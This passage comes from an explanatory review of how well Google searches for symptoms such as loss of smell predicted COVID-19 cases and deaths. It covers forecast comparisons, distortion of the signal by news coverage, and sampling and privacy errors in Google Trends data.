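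Forecasters cannot expect to improve their WIS by reporting anything other than what they believe. The score also favours forecasts closer to the truth, even when every forecast is far off. Bracher and colleagues compare forecasts centred on about 60 and 80 hospital beds when the true need is 190. The first scores 105.3 and the second 88.9, where lower is better, according to the *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022). A hospital that prepared for the second forecast's pessimistic case would have had 128 beds, compared with 118 under the first.

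### Smell and taste searches in 306 regions

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used both vintage data and the WIS, but they predicted case rates, not deaths. Each day from 9 June to 31 December 2020, they forecast the weekly average of new cases per 100,000 people, 7 to 21 days ahead, in 306 US hospital referral regions. These regions are groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals, and their populations range from about 125,000 to more than 10 million.

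Their autoregressive model used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. A second version added the same three values of one extra series:

$$Q_\tau(Y_{t+a}) = \mu + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,Y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,X_{t-7j}$$

Here $Y$ is the case rate, $X$ is the extra series and $a$ is the horizon in days. $Q_\tau$ is the level that the case rate should stay below with probability $\tau$, so 90% of outcomes should fall below it at $\tau = 0.9$. Seven values of $\tau$ give a median and three intervals. McDonald and colleagues refitted the model every day on the latest 21 days from all regions together, which gave 6,426 examples for at most seven weights. With so many examples per weight, they did not need the lasso penalty that Ma and Yang relied on, and it generally did not improve the forecasts when they tried it.

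The simple autoregressive model used for comparison was also strong, competitive with many of the best forecasts of COVID-19 cases submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The test therefore avoids the weakness of studies in which search data mostly made up for a poor baseline model.

McDonald and colleagues tried five extra series, one at a time.

| Extra series | Publication delay | Later revisions | Effect on case forecasts |
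|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms (Change Healthcare insurance claims) | 3–5 days | Large | Little gain overall |
| Outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19 (same claims) | 3–5 days | Large | Among the largest gains at short horizons |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms (other insurance claims) | 3–5 days | Considerable | Among the largest gains at short horizons |
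| Share of people who know someone ill nearby (Facebook survey) | 2 days | Rare | Moderate gain, the largest of the five at long horizons |
| Google searches about loss of smell or taste | At least 7 days, treated as 0 | None expected | Moderate gain, including when cases were rising |

Even the best model improved on the Hub's persistence baseline by only about 20% in average weighted interval score (WIS), and by about 10% at the longest horizons. Much of that improvement came from the autoregressive model alone, before any extra series was added. When McDonald and colleagues replaced each extra series with random noise that resembled it, the gain from adding the series practically disappeared, so the real series did carry information about future cases.

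The gains for case forecasts generally shrank as the horizon grew, whereas in Ma and Yang's death forecasts the gain from searches was largest four weeks ahead. Both results fit the fact that changes in smell and taste searches show up sooner in cases than in deaths. Today's searches therefore help little in predicting cases three weeks from now, but they help a good deal in predicting deaths.

Forecasters most need help when an epidemic starts to grow. McDonald and colleagues split their forecasts according to whether cases had risen by at least 25% in a week, fallen by more than 20%, or done neither. All the models were less accurate during rises, when the median forecast tended to be too low. Most of the extra series helped chiefly when cases were flat or falling, and some made the forecasts worse during rises. Only the search series improved on the autoregressive model, on average, during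 rises.

This is the best evidence that searches can help when persistence fails, but why they help is unclear. McDonald and colleagues measured how far each series ran ahead of cases at each place and time, and expected forecasts to improve most where the lead was clearest. That was true mainly when cases were falling. During rises, the link between lead and improvement was weak, so early warning may not fully explain why searches helped.

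Searches also helped with the simpler task of predicting whether a region would become a "hotspot", meaning its cases would rise by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of the region-days met this definition. McDonald and colleagues scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen hotspot a higher risk than a randomly chosen region-day without one. Guessing scores 0.5. All five series improved the AUC, but the gains were again small.

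### A signal that arrived a week late

The test used only the case data available on each forecast date, but it did not restrict the search data in this way. Google started publishing its symptom dataset only in early September 2020, so nobody outside the company could have used it for roughly 40% of the forecast dates. For the rest of the year, the figures appeared at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues nevertheless gave the model each day's search data on the same day. They argue that the delay was Google's publishing choice rather than a limitation of the data, and that Google had no reason to revise the values later.

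The test therefore fairly measures the information in the searches, but not how much they could have helped a health department in 2020. With a one-week delay, a forecast of cases seven days ahead would have relied on searches made at least 14 days before the target date. The gains shrank as the forecast horizon grew, so the delay would probably have removed some of the improvement. It is unknown how much would have remained when cases were rising.

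Other modeling choices may have hidden part of the benefit. Each region's search index has its own scale, yet the model gave all regions the same weights. It also replaced missing search data with zeros, and on average the data were missing in about two-thirds of the regions.

McDonald and colleagues also repeated their analysis with final data. Average scores were up to 10% better than with vintage data, and the ranking of the models changed. The two series based on visits for COVID-like symptoms performed almost equally well on final data, but the Change Healthcare series was clearly worse on vintage data because its first values were less reliable. A 10% distortion is a serious problem when the effects are this small. In Ma and Yang's national death forecasts, only the four-week gain in RMSE was well above 10%.

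The benefits were also less clear for whole states. Case counts are less erratic in a large population, so past cases alone predict them better. McDonald and colleagues suggest that an extra data series helped in smaller regions partly by averaging out random variation. Searches may therefore be most useful in small places, but these are also where Google most often has too few searches to publish a figure.

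### Against the Forecast Hub

For deaths, the most demanding comparison is with the forecasts that teams sent to the Forecast Hub during the epidemic, and with the Hub's ensemble, which combines all the eligible forecasts into one. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Accuracy varied greatly between models and over time. The ensemble was more consistent and, overall, more accurate than every model that contributed to it.

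Ma and Yang compared their national forecasts with the Hub's from July 2020 to March 2022. The table gives the RMSE in deaths per week.

| Forecast | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 1,481 | 1,811 | 2,169 | 2,538 | 2,000 |
| ARGO (Ma and Yang) | 1,780 | 2,183 | 2,906 | 3,610 | 2,619 |
| LANL-GrowthRate | 1,794 | 2,326 | 2,865 | 3,976 | 2,740 |
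| UA-EpiCovDA | 2,185 | 2,783 | 3,268 | 3,489 | 2,931 |
| MOBS-GLEAM COVID | 1,976 | 2,675 | 3,318 | 3,761 | 2,932 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble | 2,267 | 2,524 | 3,083 | 4,103 | 2,994 |
| Persistence | 2,070 | 2,901 | 3,773 | 4,578 | 3,330 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 1,873 | 2,886 | 4,531 | 6,966 | 4,064 |

ARGO's average error was 31% higher than that of the ensemble, the best available forecast of deaths. The difference grew from 20% one week ahead to 42% four weeks ahead, the horizon at which search data had helped ARGO most. Adding search data to this simple model closed about half of its gap with the ensemble at four weeks, but only about 6% at one week.

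ARGO beat all five individual teams on average, although LANL-GrowthRate was slightly more accurate at three weeks and UA-EpiCovDA at four. Those five were not simply the five strongest competitors. More than 100 teams had sent forecasts to the CDC, and Ma and Yang first removed every team with a gap in its submissions for the period or the states they studied. They then kept the "top 6", one of which was the Hub's ensemble, without explaining how they ranked them. Their filter excluded any team that started late or missed a week, however accurate it was. (They also mention 29 submission records, although the period covers 88 weeks. ARGO's errors are identical to those in their 88-week test, so the 29 may be left over from an earlier version.)

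The conditions were also unequal, because the Hub teams submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, while Ma and Yang ran their model afterwards and could have changed it if it had failed badly. Some of the Hub models did fail badly. UMass-MechBayes was among the better teams one week ahead, but four weeks ahead its error was 52% larger than that of persistence.

The results were similar for the state forecasts. Ma and Yang's final state method had an average RMSE of 106 deaths per week, against 89 for the ensemble and 128 for persistence. Its 95% intervals were too narrow, covering only 88.2% of outcomes one week ahead, so deaths fell outside them more than twice as often as they should have. The comparison with the Hub covers only the central forecasts, whereas a WIS would also have penalized the method for those extra misses.

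Ma and Yang suggest that their forecasts could be a useful input to the CDC's ensemble. That is plausible, because a less accurate model can still improve an ensemble if its errors differ from the others'. A model that uses searches might predict too many deaths when models based on cases predict too few. The published errors are not enough to tell whether this model would help, and Ma and Yang did not test adding it to the ensemble. Delphi, which produced the smell and taste series, sent forecasts of cases and deaths to the Hub from July 2020, but Reinhart and colleagues give survey and insurance signals, not searches, as examples of the extra data behind them.

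### Counting favourable studies

The published literature gives a more optimistic impression. Saegner and Austys (2022), in *Forecasting and Surveillance of COVID-19 Spread Using Google Trends*, reviewed studies from the first two years of the pandemic and judged 83.3% of 54 publications to be favourable. (They describe selecting 44 articles, but their lists contain 54.) The percentage combines very different kinds of evidence.

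| Group in the review | Studies | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | Mostly correlations between searches and cases or deaths |
| Favourable, with more complex methods | 7 | Mostly models that predict cases, alert levels or hospital patients |
| Unfavourable | 9 | Weak or unstable correlations, or searches that followed the news |

Only about seven of the 54 studies, or 13%, clearly built a predictive model, and the review's summaries do not name deaths as the target of any of the seven. Ma and Yang similarly wrote that most earlier authors argued that searches could help forecast COVID-19, but only a few built a model that did so. A correlation is much easier to find, but it does not show that searches add predictive information beyond recent case counts.

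The 45 favourable studies also overlap too much to count as 45 independent confirmations. Saegner and Austys found that 72.2% of the studies they reviewed used data from the first wave, roughly January to May 2020, and many covered the same countries. The most common keyword was "coronavirus", used in 53.7% of the studies, while 31.5% used searches about smell or taste. In one of the unfavourable studies, Sato and colleagues tested keywords that earlier researchers had proposed as predictors, using data from nine countries up to October 2020, and concluded that the keywords might be unreliable. This would be expected if some of the original matches were accidental.

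A count of favourable results also ignores the size of each benefit, so a 1% gain and a 30% gain count equally. Researchers may also be less likely to publish failures. Saegner and Austys call for tests on later periods. The 83.3% shows that a link between searches and COVID-19 was easy to find early in the pandemic, but it doesn't measure how often searches improved forecasts, especially forecasts of deaths.

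### What official forecasts predict in 2026

The CDC no longer produces the death forecasts with which Ma and Yang compared their model, though it keeps an archive of the old ensemble forecasts of cases and deaths. According to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, the agency now runs the Hub itself, requires teams to forecast weekly hospital admissions, and lets them also forecast the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19. The forecasts extend three weeks beyond the current week.

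CDC's *Behind the Model* explains the choice to forecast hospital admissions. They are more common than deaths and often numerous enough to forecast, and hospitals can act on the forecasts by adding staff or postponing elective surgery. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), updated on 16 October, lists 13 forecasts of admissions from 12 groups and four forecasts of emergency visits from three groups. For the week ending 24 October, the ensemble predicted about 3,600 admissions nationwide, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800.

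Every team uses the official admissions data, and some add other sources. CDC mentions wastewater as an example but not searches, so there is no sign that the official forecasts use search data, although one of the 12 groups may. If one does, the effect is probably small, because the ensemble is the median of the submitted forecasts and one model among 13 could move it only slightly.

Forecasters also have more alternatives to search data than they did in 2020. Hospital admissions tend to follow emergency visits by one to two weeks, so the visits now provide some of the early warning that researchers had hoped to get from searches. Official data still have gaps. In the week to 10 October 2026, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported their admissions in 33 states and other jurisdictions, and CDC warns that this could make the forecasts less reliable. A year earlier, the agency had stopped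 updating its respiratory data after 26 September 2025. PopHIVE's *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) describes how the project kept tracking current trends in COVID-19 and other infections during the pause, using electronic health records and Google searches. It did not use them to forecast deaths.

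## What happens when news coverage drives the searches?

Google's index of search volume does not show why people search. When newspapers report a new symptom, healthy readers look it up, and a model that relies on searches then predicts too many deaths.

### How a headline becomes a false forecast

Suppose a model adds 2 daily deaths to its forecast for each point on the index for "loss of smell", with a lag of 24 days. The index normally stands at 20. On day 0 newspapers name loss of smell as a symptom, and curiosity pushes the index to 60. The 40 extra points add 80 deaths to the forecast for day 24. If the index stays at 60 for two weeks, the forecast is 80 deaths too high each day from day 24 to day 37, a total of 1,120.

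Until day 24, the death count does not contradict the forecast, and the extra searches look just like a real early warning. Case counts might raise doubts sooner, because they should rise about ten days after infected people search for loss of smell, and here they would not.

Velichko and Mahmoud describe two routes that lead people to search for symptoms. In the symptom-led route, a person catches the virus, loses the sense of smell, searches, takes a test and only then enters the case count, so searches come before cases. In the attention-led route, reported cases rise, newspapers write about the symptoms, and readers look them up, so searches come after cases. Both can happen in the same week, which helps to explain why some studies found that searches about smell loss came before cases and others found that they came after.

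### The interview of 16 March 2020

On 16 March 2020 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview in which the German virologist Hendrik Streeck described loss of smell and taste as symptoms of COVID-19. Media around the world reported on the interview. In *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020) used that date to separate searches made before the publicity from those made after it.

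Seventeen countries had enough searches for anosmia to analyze. These searches began to rise in the week of the interview in ten countries, in the following week in five, and earlier in Italy and Switzerland. Searches for ageusia began to rise in the week of the interview or the week after in 13 of the 15 countries with enough data.

Smell searches took off in the same week of mid-March in Brazil and France. Infections were also growing quickly in France, so the rise there doesn't prove a media effect. The rise in Brazil is harder to explain by illness, because the country had reported fewer than one case per million people by 15 March, compared with 81 in France and 411 in Italy.

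Sousa-Pinto and colleagues then correlated daily searches for the two symptoms with daily deaths, using only the days before 16 March and starting from each country's first death.

| Country | Deaths per million by 15 March | Correlation of searches with deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30.0 | 0.78 |
| Spain | 6.2 | 0.76 |
| France | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| United Kingdom | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| United States | 0.2 | −0.14 |

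Sousa-Pinto and colleagues conclude that searches mostly reflect symptoms when many people are ill and the media are not yet discussing the symptom. The pattern fits this conclusion, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. They compare searches with deaths on the same day, although searches prompted by symptoms should come about three weeks before deaths. Any two series that grow quickly at the same time will correlate, whatever the cause. The American correlation covers only 16 days and the British one 11. In the United States, even the sign of the correlation depended on the symptom, at −0.55 for smell alone and +0.33 for taste alone.

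The comparison between countries is more persuasive. Before the interview, Italians searched for these symptoms more than anyone else, as expected given the state of their epidemic. After it, searches in France, Spain and the United Kingdom overtook Italy's. In most countries, searches surged for about a week and then fell sharply.

Alarm that raises searches everywhere at once also distorts how far searches appear to run ahead of deaths, as it may have done for cases in South Africa. Lampos and colleagues shifted each country's deaths back in time until they best matched its search score. The best shift was 17 days in France, 18 in Italy and Greece, 25 in the United States, 35 in Canada and 52 in South Africa. The disease does not take twice as long to kill people in Canada as in France, and these figures already include the team's correction for news, so the correction cannot have removed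 all of the distortion.

### A control test in Italy and the United States

Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, followed Italy and the United States for longer, from 4 March to 25 August 2020, and compared searches with new cases rather than deaths. As a control, they included searches for sight and hearing loss, neither of which was a known symptom of COVID-19. If those searches had also followed the epidemic, general anxiety about health would have been a better explanation than symptoms for the taste and smell searches.

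They first compared regions within a country, one week at a time. In the weeks with the strongest correlations, regions with more new cases per person also tended to have more searches for the two symptoms. Across Italian regions, the correlation for 11–17 March was 0.97 for smell and 0.91 for taste. Across US states, it was 0.74 and 0.81 for 1–7 April. The control searches had a consistently low correlation with cases in the United States, but in Italy they were too rare to give regional figures.

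In the other weeks that Asseo and colleagues examined, the correlations for smell and taste searches were low or too uncertain to interpret. The team also correlated national searches with national cases over every 31-day period. In Italy the correlation declined gradually. In the United States it fluctuated, and searches did not follow the long rise in cases from mid-June to the peak on 17 July. The team concluded that symptom searches were not reliable for monitoring the pandemic.

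That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The team compared searches and cases on the same day. If searches run about ten days ahead, they start to fall while cases are still rising, so a same-day correlation over 31 days drops near every peak even if searches predict cases very well. Wider testing also exaggerated the size of the summer wave relative to the spring one. Neither point fully explains why searches did not follow a month-long rise in cases.

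Asseo and colleagues also counted online news articles that mentioned the symptoms. In the United States, the daily number of articles correlated at 0.50 with smell searches and 0.26 with taste searches. In Italy, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.09. Even for US smell searches, article counts accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

The difference between the countries probably comes from the order of events. Italy had about 30,000 cases by 16 March, seven times as many as the United States, and Italian searches had started to rise before the first reports about the symptoms. The strongest regional correlation came before Italian coverage peaked on 23–24 March. In the United States, news and searches peaked together, and cases surged only after the symptoms had become well known. Researchers therefore cannot use American data from that spring to cleanly separate people who had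 lost their sense of smell from people who had read about it.

### Attention that lasts for weeks

Searches driven by curiosity can stay high for much longer than a day. In April 2020 dermatologists reported an unexpected number of patients with chilblain-like lesions, which are sore, discoloured patches on the toes and fingers. Huynh Dagher, Lamé and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Media Coverage and Governmental Policies on Google Queries*, measured how searches responded in six countries. Doctors mainly saw these lesions in people with mild infections or no other symptoms, so a surge in searches for the lesions should be a poor predictor of future deaths.

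For each country, the team fitted a line to the daily search index that could jump and change slope at the start of lockdown and at the first press report about the lesions. After the press report, the index jumped by 31 points in Spain, 19 in France, 15 in Italy and 11 in the United States. It did not jump significantly in Germany or the United Kingdom, so publicity does not always have this effect.

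Search interest faded slowly after the jump. The fitted slopes add up to a decline of about 0.8 points a day in France, so the extra 19 points took more than three weeks to disappear. In Spain the decline was about 0.7 points a day, and part of the jump remained when the data ended in mid-May. These are rough estimates, because the fitted lines explained only about a third of the variation.

Searches for flu were inflated for a similar length of time. Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, used four years of data to predict how often Americans would search for flu in the year after the country's first COVID-19 case. Actual searches exceeded the 95% range of the predictions in 6 of the first 13 weeks. The correlation between flu searches and doctors' reports of flu-like illness fell from 0.90 the previous year to 0.64, while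 the correlation with flu news stayed at about 0.7. Some of the extra searches may have come from people with COVID-19 who thought they had flu, so news was probably not the only cause.

Ming, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19* that searches for "coronavirus", "covid-19" and "pneumonia" ran 0 to 17 days ahead of the daily number of news items in eight countries between January and April 2020. Searches and news had a correlation of up to 0.8. If news prompts searches, one might expect the news to come first.

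This result does not show that people searched without having seen the news. The first few reports of a new threat can send many people to Google, while newspapers keep covering it for weeks. Here, searches dropped back in April but coverage remained high. The 17-day lead came from the United States and was the longest that Ming and colleagues tested, so the best match may lie outside their range. Still, the result means that article counts are a poor measure of how many people search out of curiosity.

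### Can a model subtract the worried?

Lampos and colleagues nevertheless used the number of articles to estimate how much of their search score came from worry. They assume that the score $g$ on any day is the sum of a part from infected people, $g_p$, and a part from concerned people, $g_c$. The share from infected people is $\gamma$:

$$g = g_p + g_c \qquad g_p = \gamma g$$

Nobody can observe $\gamma$ directly, so they estimate it each day in three steps:

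1. Predict the day's score from the scores of the previous two days, and call the size of the error $\epsilon_1$.
2. Predict it again, adding the share of news articles that mentioned COVID-19 on that day and the two days before, and call the error $\epsilon_2$.
3. Divide the second error by the first. If the news did not reduce the error, set the share to 1.

$$\gamma = \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon_2}{\epsilon_1}\right)$$

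The team fits both models to data from the previous 56 days and smooths $\gamma$ over a week. Suppose the true score is 0.50, the first model predicts 0.45 and the second predicts 0.46. The errors are then 0.05 and 0.04, so $\gamma$ is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The method attributes 0.40 of the score to infected people and 0.10 to worry.

The errors show how much the news helps to explain unexpected day-to-day changes in searching, but $\gamma$ is supposed to describe the whole level of searching, so a ratio of errors is not a share of searches. These invented cases show how much the ratio and the share can differ.

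| Situation | True share from infected people | Error without news | Error with news | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry is widespread but steady | 20% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 100% |
| Worry is rare but changes with each headline | 95% | 0.020 | 0.004 | 20% |

When yesterday's searches already predict today's, news coverage adds nothing to the prediction, so the method treats every searcher as infected. When news coverage explains most of the small daily fluctuations in searches, the method discards the signal, even if almost all of it was genuine.

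Random variation also lowers the estimate. If news had no effect and the error ratio alternated between 0.8 and 1.25, the method would keep the 0.8 but replace the 1.25 with 1. The average would be 0.9, so the method would remove a tenth of the real signal. News coverage may also grow because infections are growing, in which case the correction removes some of the information a forecaster wants.

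The correction reduced the search score by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of its peak and by 3.3% at other times. News plausibly mattered most around the peak, but a cut of that size would do little about the false forecast described above. It would lower the index from 60 to about 50, when only 20 points come from illness, so the forecast would be about 60 deaths a day too high instead of 80. The correction could be larger on the day of a sudden spike, since 16.4% is an average.

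Lampos and colleagues had one independent check, a scheme in England that tested swabs from general practice patients, many of whom had no COVID-19 symptoms. The weekly share of positive swabs had a correlation of 0.816 with the original search score and 0.855 with the corrected one, a small improvement. A different model, which used Italian case counts to set the weight of each query, reached 0.954 without any news correction. Learning which queries follow infections may therefore work better than estimating worry from the number of articles. The team did not use the news correction to forecast deaths, so its effect on the accuracy of those forecasts is unknown.

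They also argue that news did not drive most of their queries. Italy had the first major outbreak in Europe, and it received attention abroad. If foreign news had driven searches, the course of the Italian epidemic should have helped to predict searches elsewhere, but it did not for more than 70% of the search terms. The team criticises Sousa-Pinto and colleagues for using very few terms and for not testing whether news came before searches.

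This argument is reasonable but incomplete. It is based on the number of search terms rather than the number of searches, and the remaining terms could include the most popular ones. The test also uses the Italian epidemic as a stand-in for news, so it does not cover the effect of domestic stories. Even so, the two findings are compatible, because most of the 19 symptoms in the score by Lampos and colleagues were familiar, such as cough and fever, whereas Sousa-Pinto and colleagues studied two symptoms that suddenly became news.

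### Which remedies would catch a two-week wave?

Other researchers have tried simpler remedies. The table compares how well each should work when publicity lasts one day and when it lasts two weeks.

| Remedy | One-day spike | Two-week wave |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out data from early 2020 | Helps only if the spike falls in that period | Helps only if the wave falls in that period |
| Filter out extreme values | Usually removes it | Removes one day at most |
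| Average searches over two weeks | Spreads it out | Leaves most of it |
| Refit the model every day | Little effect on the weight | Cuts the weight, but too late |
| Correct for news volume | Partial | Works mainly at the start and end |
| Choose queries that follow cases, not news | Good, if the query's behaviour does not change | Good, if the query's behaviour does not change |

Ma and Yang sensibly excluded the months before April 2020 when they chose their queries and lags, but the press reports about chilblains appeared between 6 and 20 April, within the period they kept. Excluding past months also doesn't protect a live model from future news coverage.

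Ma and Yang's outlier filter can remove a one-day spike but not a week of news-driven searches, partly because the first high values raise the filter's limit. If the index has been at 20 for a week and jumps to 60, the filter removes the first 60. By the second day, the past week contains six values of 20 and one of 60. Their average is about 26 and their standard deviation about 15, so the limit, three standard deviations above the average, is about 71 and a second 60 passes. Ma and Yang say that the filter improves accuracy, but they don't compare the model with a version that lacks it.

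Lampos and colleagues smooth each search series with a 14-day weighted average, in which today has a weight of 1, yesterday 1/2, the day before 1/3 and so on. A one-day spike of 40 points then adds about 12 points on the first day, 6 on the second and 4 on the third. This lowers the peak, but the spike still adds 40 points in total over the two weeks, so a model that adds 2 deaths per point still predicts 80 deaths too many.

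Refitting can cut the weight on searches only after the predicted deaths have failed to appear, and it can then cut the weight too far. Suppose searches by ill people rise steadily from 10 to 50 over the 56 days of training data, and each point is followed by 2 deaths. Publicity also adds 40 points on 14 of those days, at times unrelated to the rise. In a regression on searches alone, the estimated weight would fall from 2 deaths per point to about 0.6, because publicity adds variation in searches (a variance of 300, against 138 from illness) without a matching variation in deaths. If illness then raised the index by another 40 points, the forecast would rise by 25 deaths instead of 80. The model would be slow to respond to a real increase in illness until the publicity had dropped out of the training data, about two months later. A single day of publicity would reduce the weight only to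 about 1.7.

The correction for news volume has a different weakness. Once the search index has stayed at 60 for several days, its values from the previous two days predict it well, whether or not the searchers are ill. Adding news volume then barely improves the prediction, so the estimated share of searches from infected people moves back towards 1 while the publicity continues.

Mesquita, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from pandemics*, tried to select queries that publicity affects less. They used an algorithm to sort 63 Spanish search terms into three groups, using only the shapes of their search-volume curves. One group had a correlation of 0.71 with COVID-19 cases and 0.52 with news coverage. Another correlated at 0.13 with cases and 0.71 with news, and the third followed neither closely. They then trained models on Spain's first wave and tested them on the second. A linear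 model that used only the first group explained 96% of the variation in cases, compared with 46% for a model that used all the terms.

The 96% likely overstates the model's accuracy. The team formed the groups from data up to September 2020, which included the start of the wave used for the test. They also appear to have rescaled each wave to the same average and spread, so the test would show whether the model got the shape of the wave right but not its size. The model estimated current cases, not future deaths.

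Mesquita and colleagues ran a cleaner test on flu. They grouped US search terms by how they behaved in the 2009 pandemic, then tested them on flu seasons from 2014 to 2019. In a linear model, the group that had followed cases explained 81% of the variation, compared with 71% for all the terms together. Medical knowledge alone would not have produced the same groups. "Flu treatment" followed cases, while "oseltamivir", a flu drug, followed the news. Mesquita and colleagues suggest that journalists mention the drug by name but patients may not remember it.

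Selecting queries in this way could handle a news wave of any length, because it removes the queries that are sensitive to news. However, it assumes that people keep using each query as they did before, and searches for "loss of smell" changed when the symptom became news. Subtracting the national average from each state's searches, as Abbas and colleagues did, would also remove the effect of a two-week national news wave, but it would remove the effect of any national rise in illness too.

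### Do later waves answer the objection?

Most of the evidence that news drove these searches comes from the first few months of the pandemic. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues' data end on 11 April 2020, and Asseo and colleagues' data end that August. Toomre and colleagues found correlations in five countries that extend to late summer 2022, well after loss of smell had stopped being a novelty.

Toomre and colleagues report that American searches reached similar heights in all the major waves. If publicity had been the main cause, searches should have surged in March 2020 and then faded as people became familiar with the symptom. Each wave brought new headlines, so this does not rule out an effect of news. But coverage tends to grow with a wave's cases and deaths, so the searches it prompts should not consistently peak two to three weeks before deaths do. Toomre and colleagues did not correct for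 news coverage, which they list as a possible source of bias.

Velichko and Mahmoud's two-way test supports the same interpretation for the United States between 2020 and 2023, because reported cases did not help predict searches for "loss of smell".

The flu searches also suggest that the disturbance was worst at the beginning. Cai and Sousa-Pinto found that national searches stayed within the predicted range after the first 13 weeks. In New York, however, flu searches went outside the range in 11 of the remaining 39 weeks.

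## What else weakens the link between searches and deaths?

Even if only sick people searched, a forecast based on their searches could still be wrong. Google's figures contain errors unrelated to why people search, and the number of deaths associated with a given volume of searches changes with the virus, immunity and people's habits.

### Two downloads, two histories

Google draws a new sample of searches for Google Trends every day, so a researcher who requests the same query, place and dates on Monday and again on Tuesday gets slightly different data. If a sample contains $k$ searches for a query, that count typically varies by about $\sqrt{k}$ by chance, or about 2% for 2,500 searches and 20% for 25.

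Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, compared repeated downloads of economic topics. Two downloads of the same series had a correlation as low as 0.496, even for a fairly popular topic. Errors of this size hide much of a real relationship. If the errors in the two downloads are independent and equally large,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{downloads}}}$$

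A query whose true correlation with later deaths is 0.90 would then show a correlation of only 0.63, and so explain 40% of the variation in deaths instead of 81%.

For *Reliability of Google Trends*, Rovetta (2021) downloaded the same past data on "coronavirus" and "covid" day after day in December 2020. Across Italian regions, the correlation between search interest in the spring and the number of cases was 0.04 with one day's download and 0.29 with another's. Results were steadier for whole countries, where the correlation for February to December 2020 stayed between 0.10 and 0.11, apart from one outlying day.

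Popular queries in a large country are also fairly safe from sampling error. Mesquita and colleagues compared automated downloads of several US flu and COVID-19 queries with exports from the Google Trends website, and every correlation was above 0.94. They had excluded rare queries, which sampling affects most.

Rovetta recommends averaging downloads made on several different days. This works well for a study of the past, but Google's servers store each answer for 24 hours, so a forecaster gets only one new sample a day, and halving the sampling error takes four. The newest values, which matter most for a forecast, are always averaged from the fewest downloads.

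Google sometimes changes the sampling method too. On 18 July 2022 it altered Google Health Trends, its interface for approved health researchers, and applied the change to all data from 1 January 2022. In *Infodemiologists Beware*, Myburgh (2022) compared data on 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded a month before the change and again four days after it. The median correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96 for 2019 to 2021, but 0.26 for the first months of 2022, and the new values for those months were generally higher. Part of the fall in correlation may come from the shorter period, because about 20 weeks contain less real variation than a full year, but that would not explain why the values rose.

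The change complicates the best evidence on later waves. Toomre and colleagues also used this interface, and because their series runs into September 2022, they must have downloaded at least the end of it after the change. If they downloaded the whole series then, the new sampling may partly explain why American searches for loss of smell and taste looked as high in the Omicron wave as in earlier ones.

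### False zeros and privacy gaps

Small places have a worse problem, because Google shows a 0 when a query is too rare. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* describes repeated downloads of data on the same 161 flu queries for the United States as a whole, the states and Washington, DC. Zeros made up 64% of the values on 11 February 2024, 84% two weeks later and 87% by 21 April. Americans' past searches had not changed, and the suspected cause is an update to Google's algorithm.

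The values Google does publish can also be misleading. In Rovetta's data for February to December 2020, a third of the Italian cities had no value on at least some days. Perugia was missing on 7 of the 13 days and scored 98 or 100 on the other six, at or near the top of the national ranking. Taranto appeared once, with a score of 100. These scores are probably so high because a small city passes Google's threshold only when the day's sample happens to include unusually many relevant searches, so its published values are mostly overestimates.

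A study of Lyme disease, *Identifying the geographic leading edge of Lyme disease in the United States*, found a similar problem. The study drew 30 samples for each of 206 US media markets. Where many samples were missing, the remaining values varied widely and were sometimes implausibly large. For "tick bite", 30 markets had no value for any year from 2004 to 2021.

Privacy noise leaves gaps in Google's symptom dataset, so McDonald and colleagues had smell and taste search data for an average of only 105 of their 306 hospital regions. They filled the gaps with zeros because the gaps occur where few people search.

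CMU Delphi's *Google Symptoms*, the documentation for the Carnegie Mellon group's version of the dataset, describes an average of searches for anosmia, ageusia and dysgeusia (a distorted sense of taste). If Google withholds one or two of these, Delphi counts them as 0. That is a reasonable choice, but it can create false jumps. The invented figures below show a region where searches for ageusia rise slightly and pass Google's threshold for publishing them.

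| Week | Anosmia | Ageusia | Dysgeusia | True average | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 19 (withheld) | 8 (withheld) | 19.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 | 8 (withheld) | 19.7 | 17 |

The true average rises by less than 4%, but the published average rises by 70%, which a forecasting model would treat as the start of a wave.

Data faults can affect large places too. Delphi reports that an outage in the data supply made all its symptom signals 25% to 50% too low between 13 May and 6 August 2024, and the lost data cannot be recovered. The outage also affected a control group of searches unrelated to COVID-19, such as type 2 diabetes and hair loss. A forecaster watching that group could have recognised the fall as an error. Dividing the symptom searches by the control would have removed much of the error, provided that both fell by similar proportions.

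### Can cleaning repair the data?

Djorno, Santillana and Yang developed a three-step remedy in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* and tested it on flu, not COVID-19.

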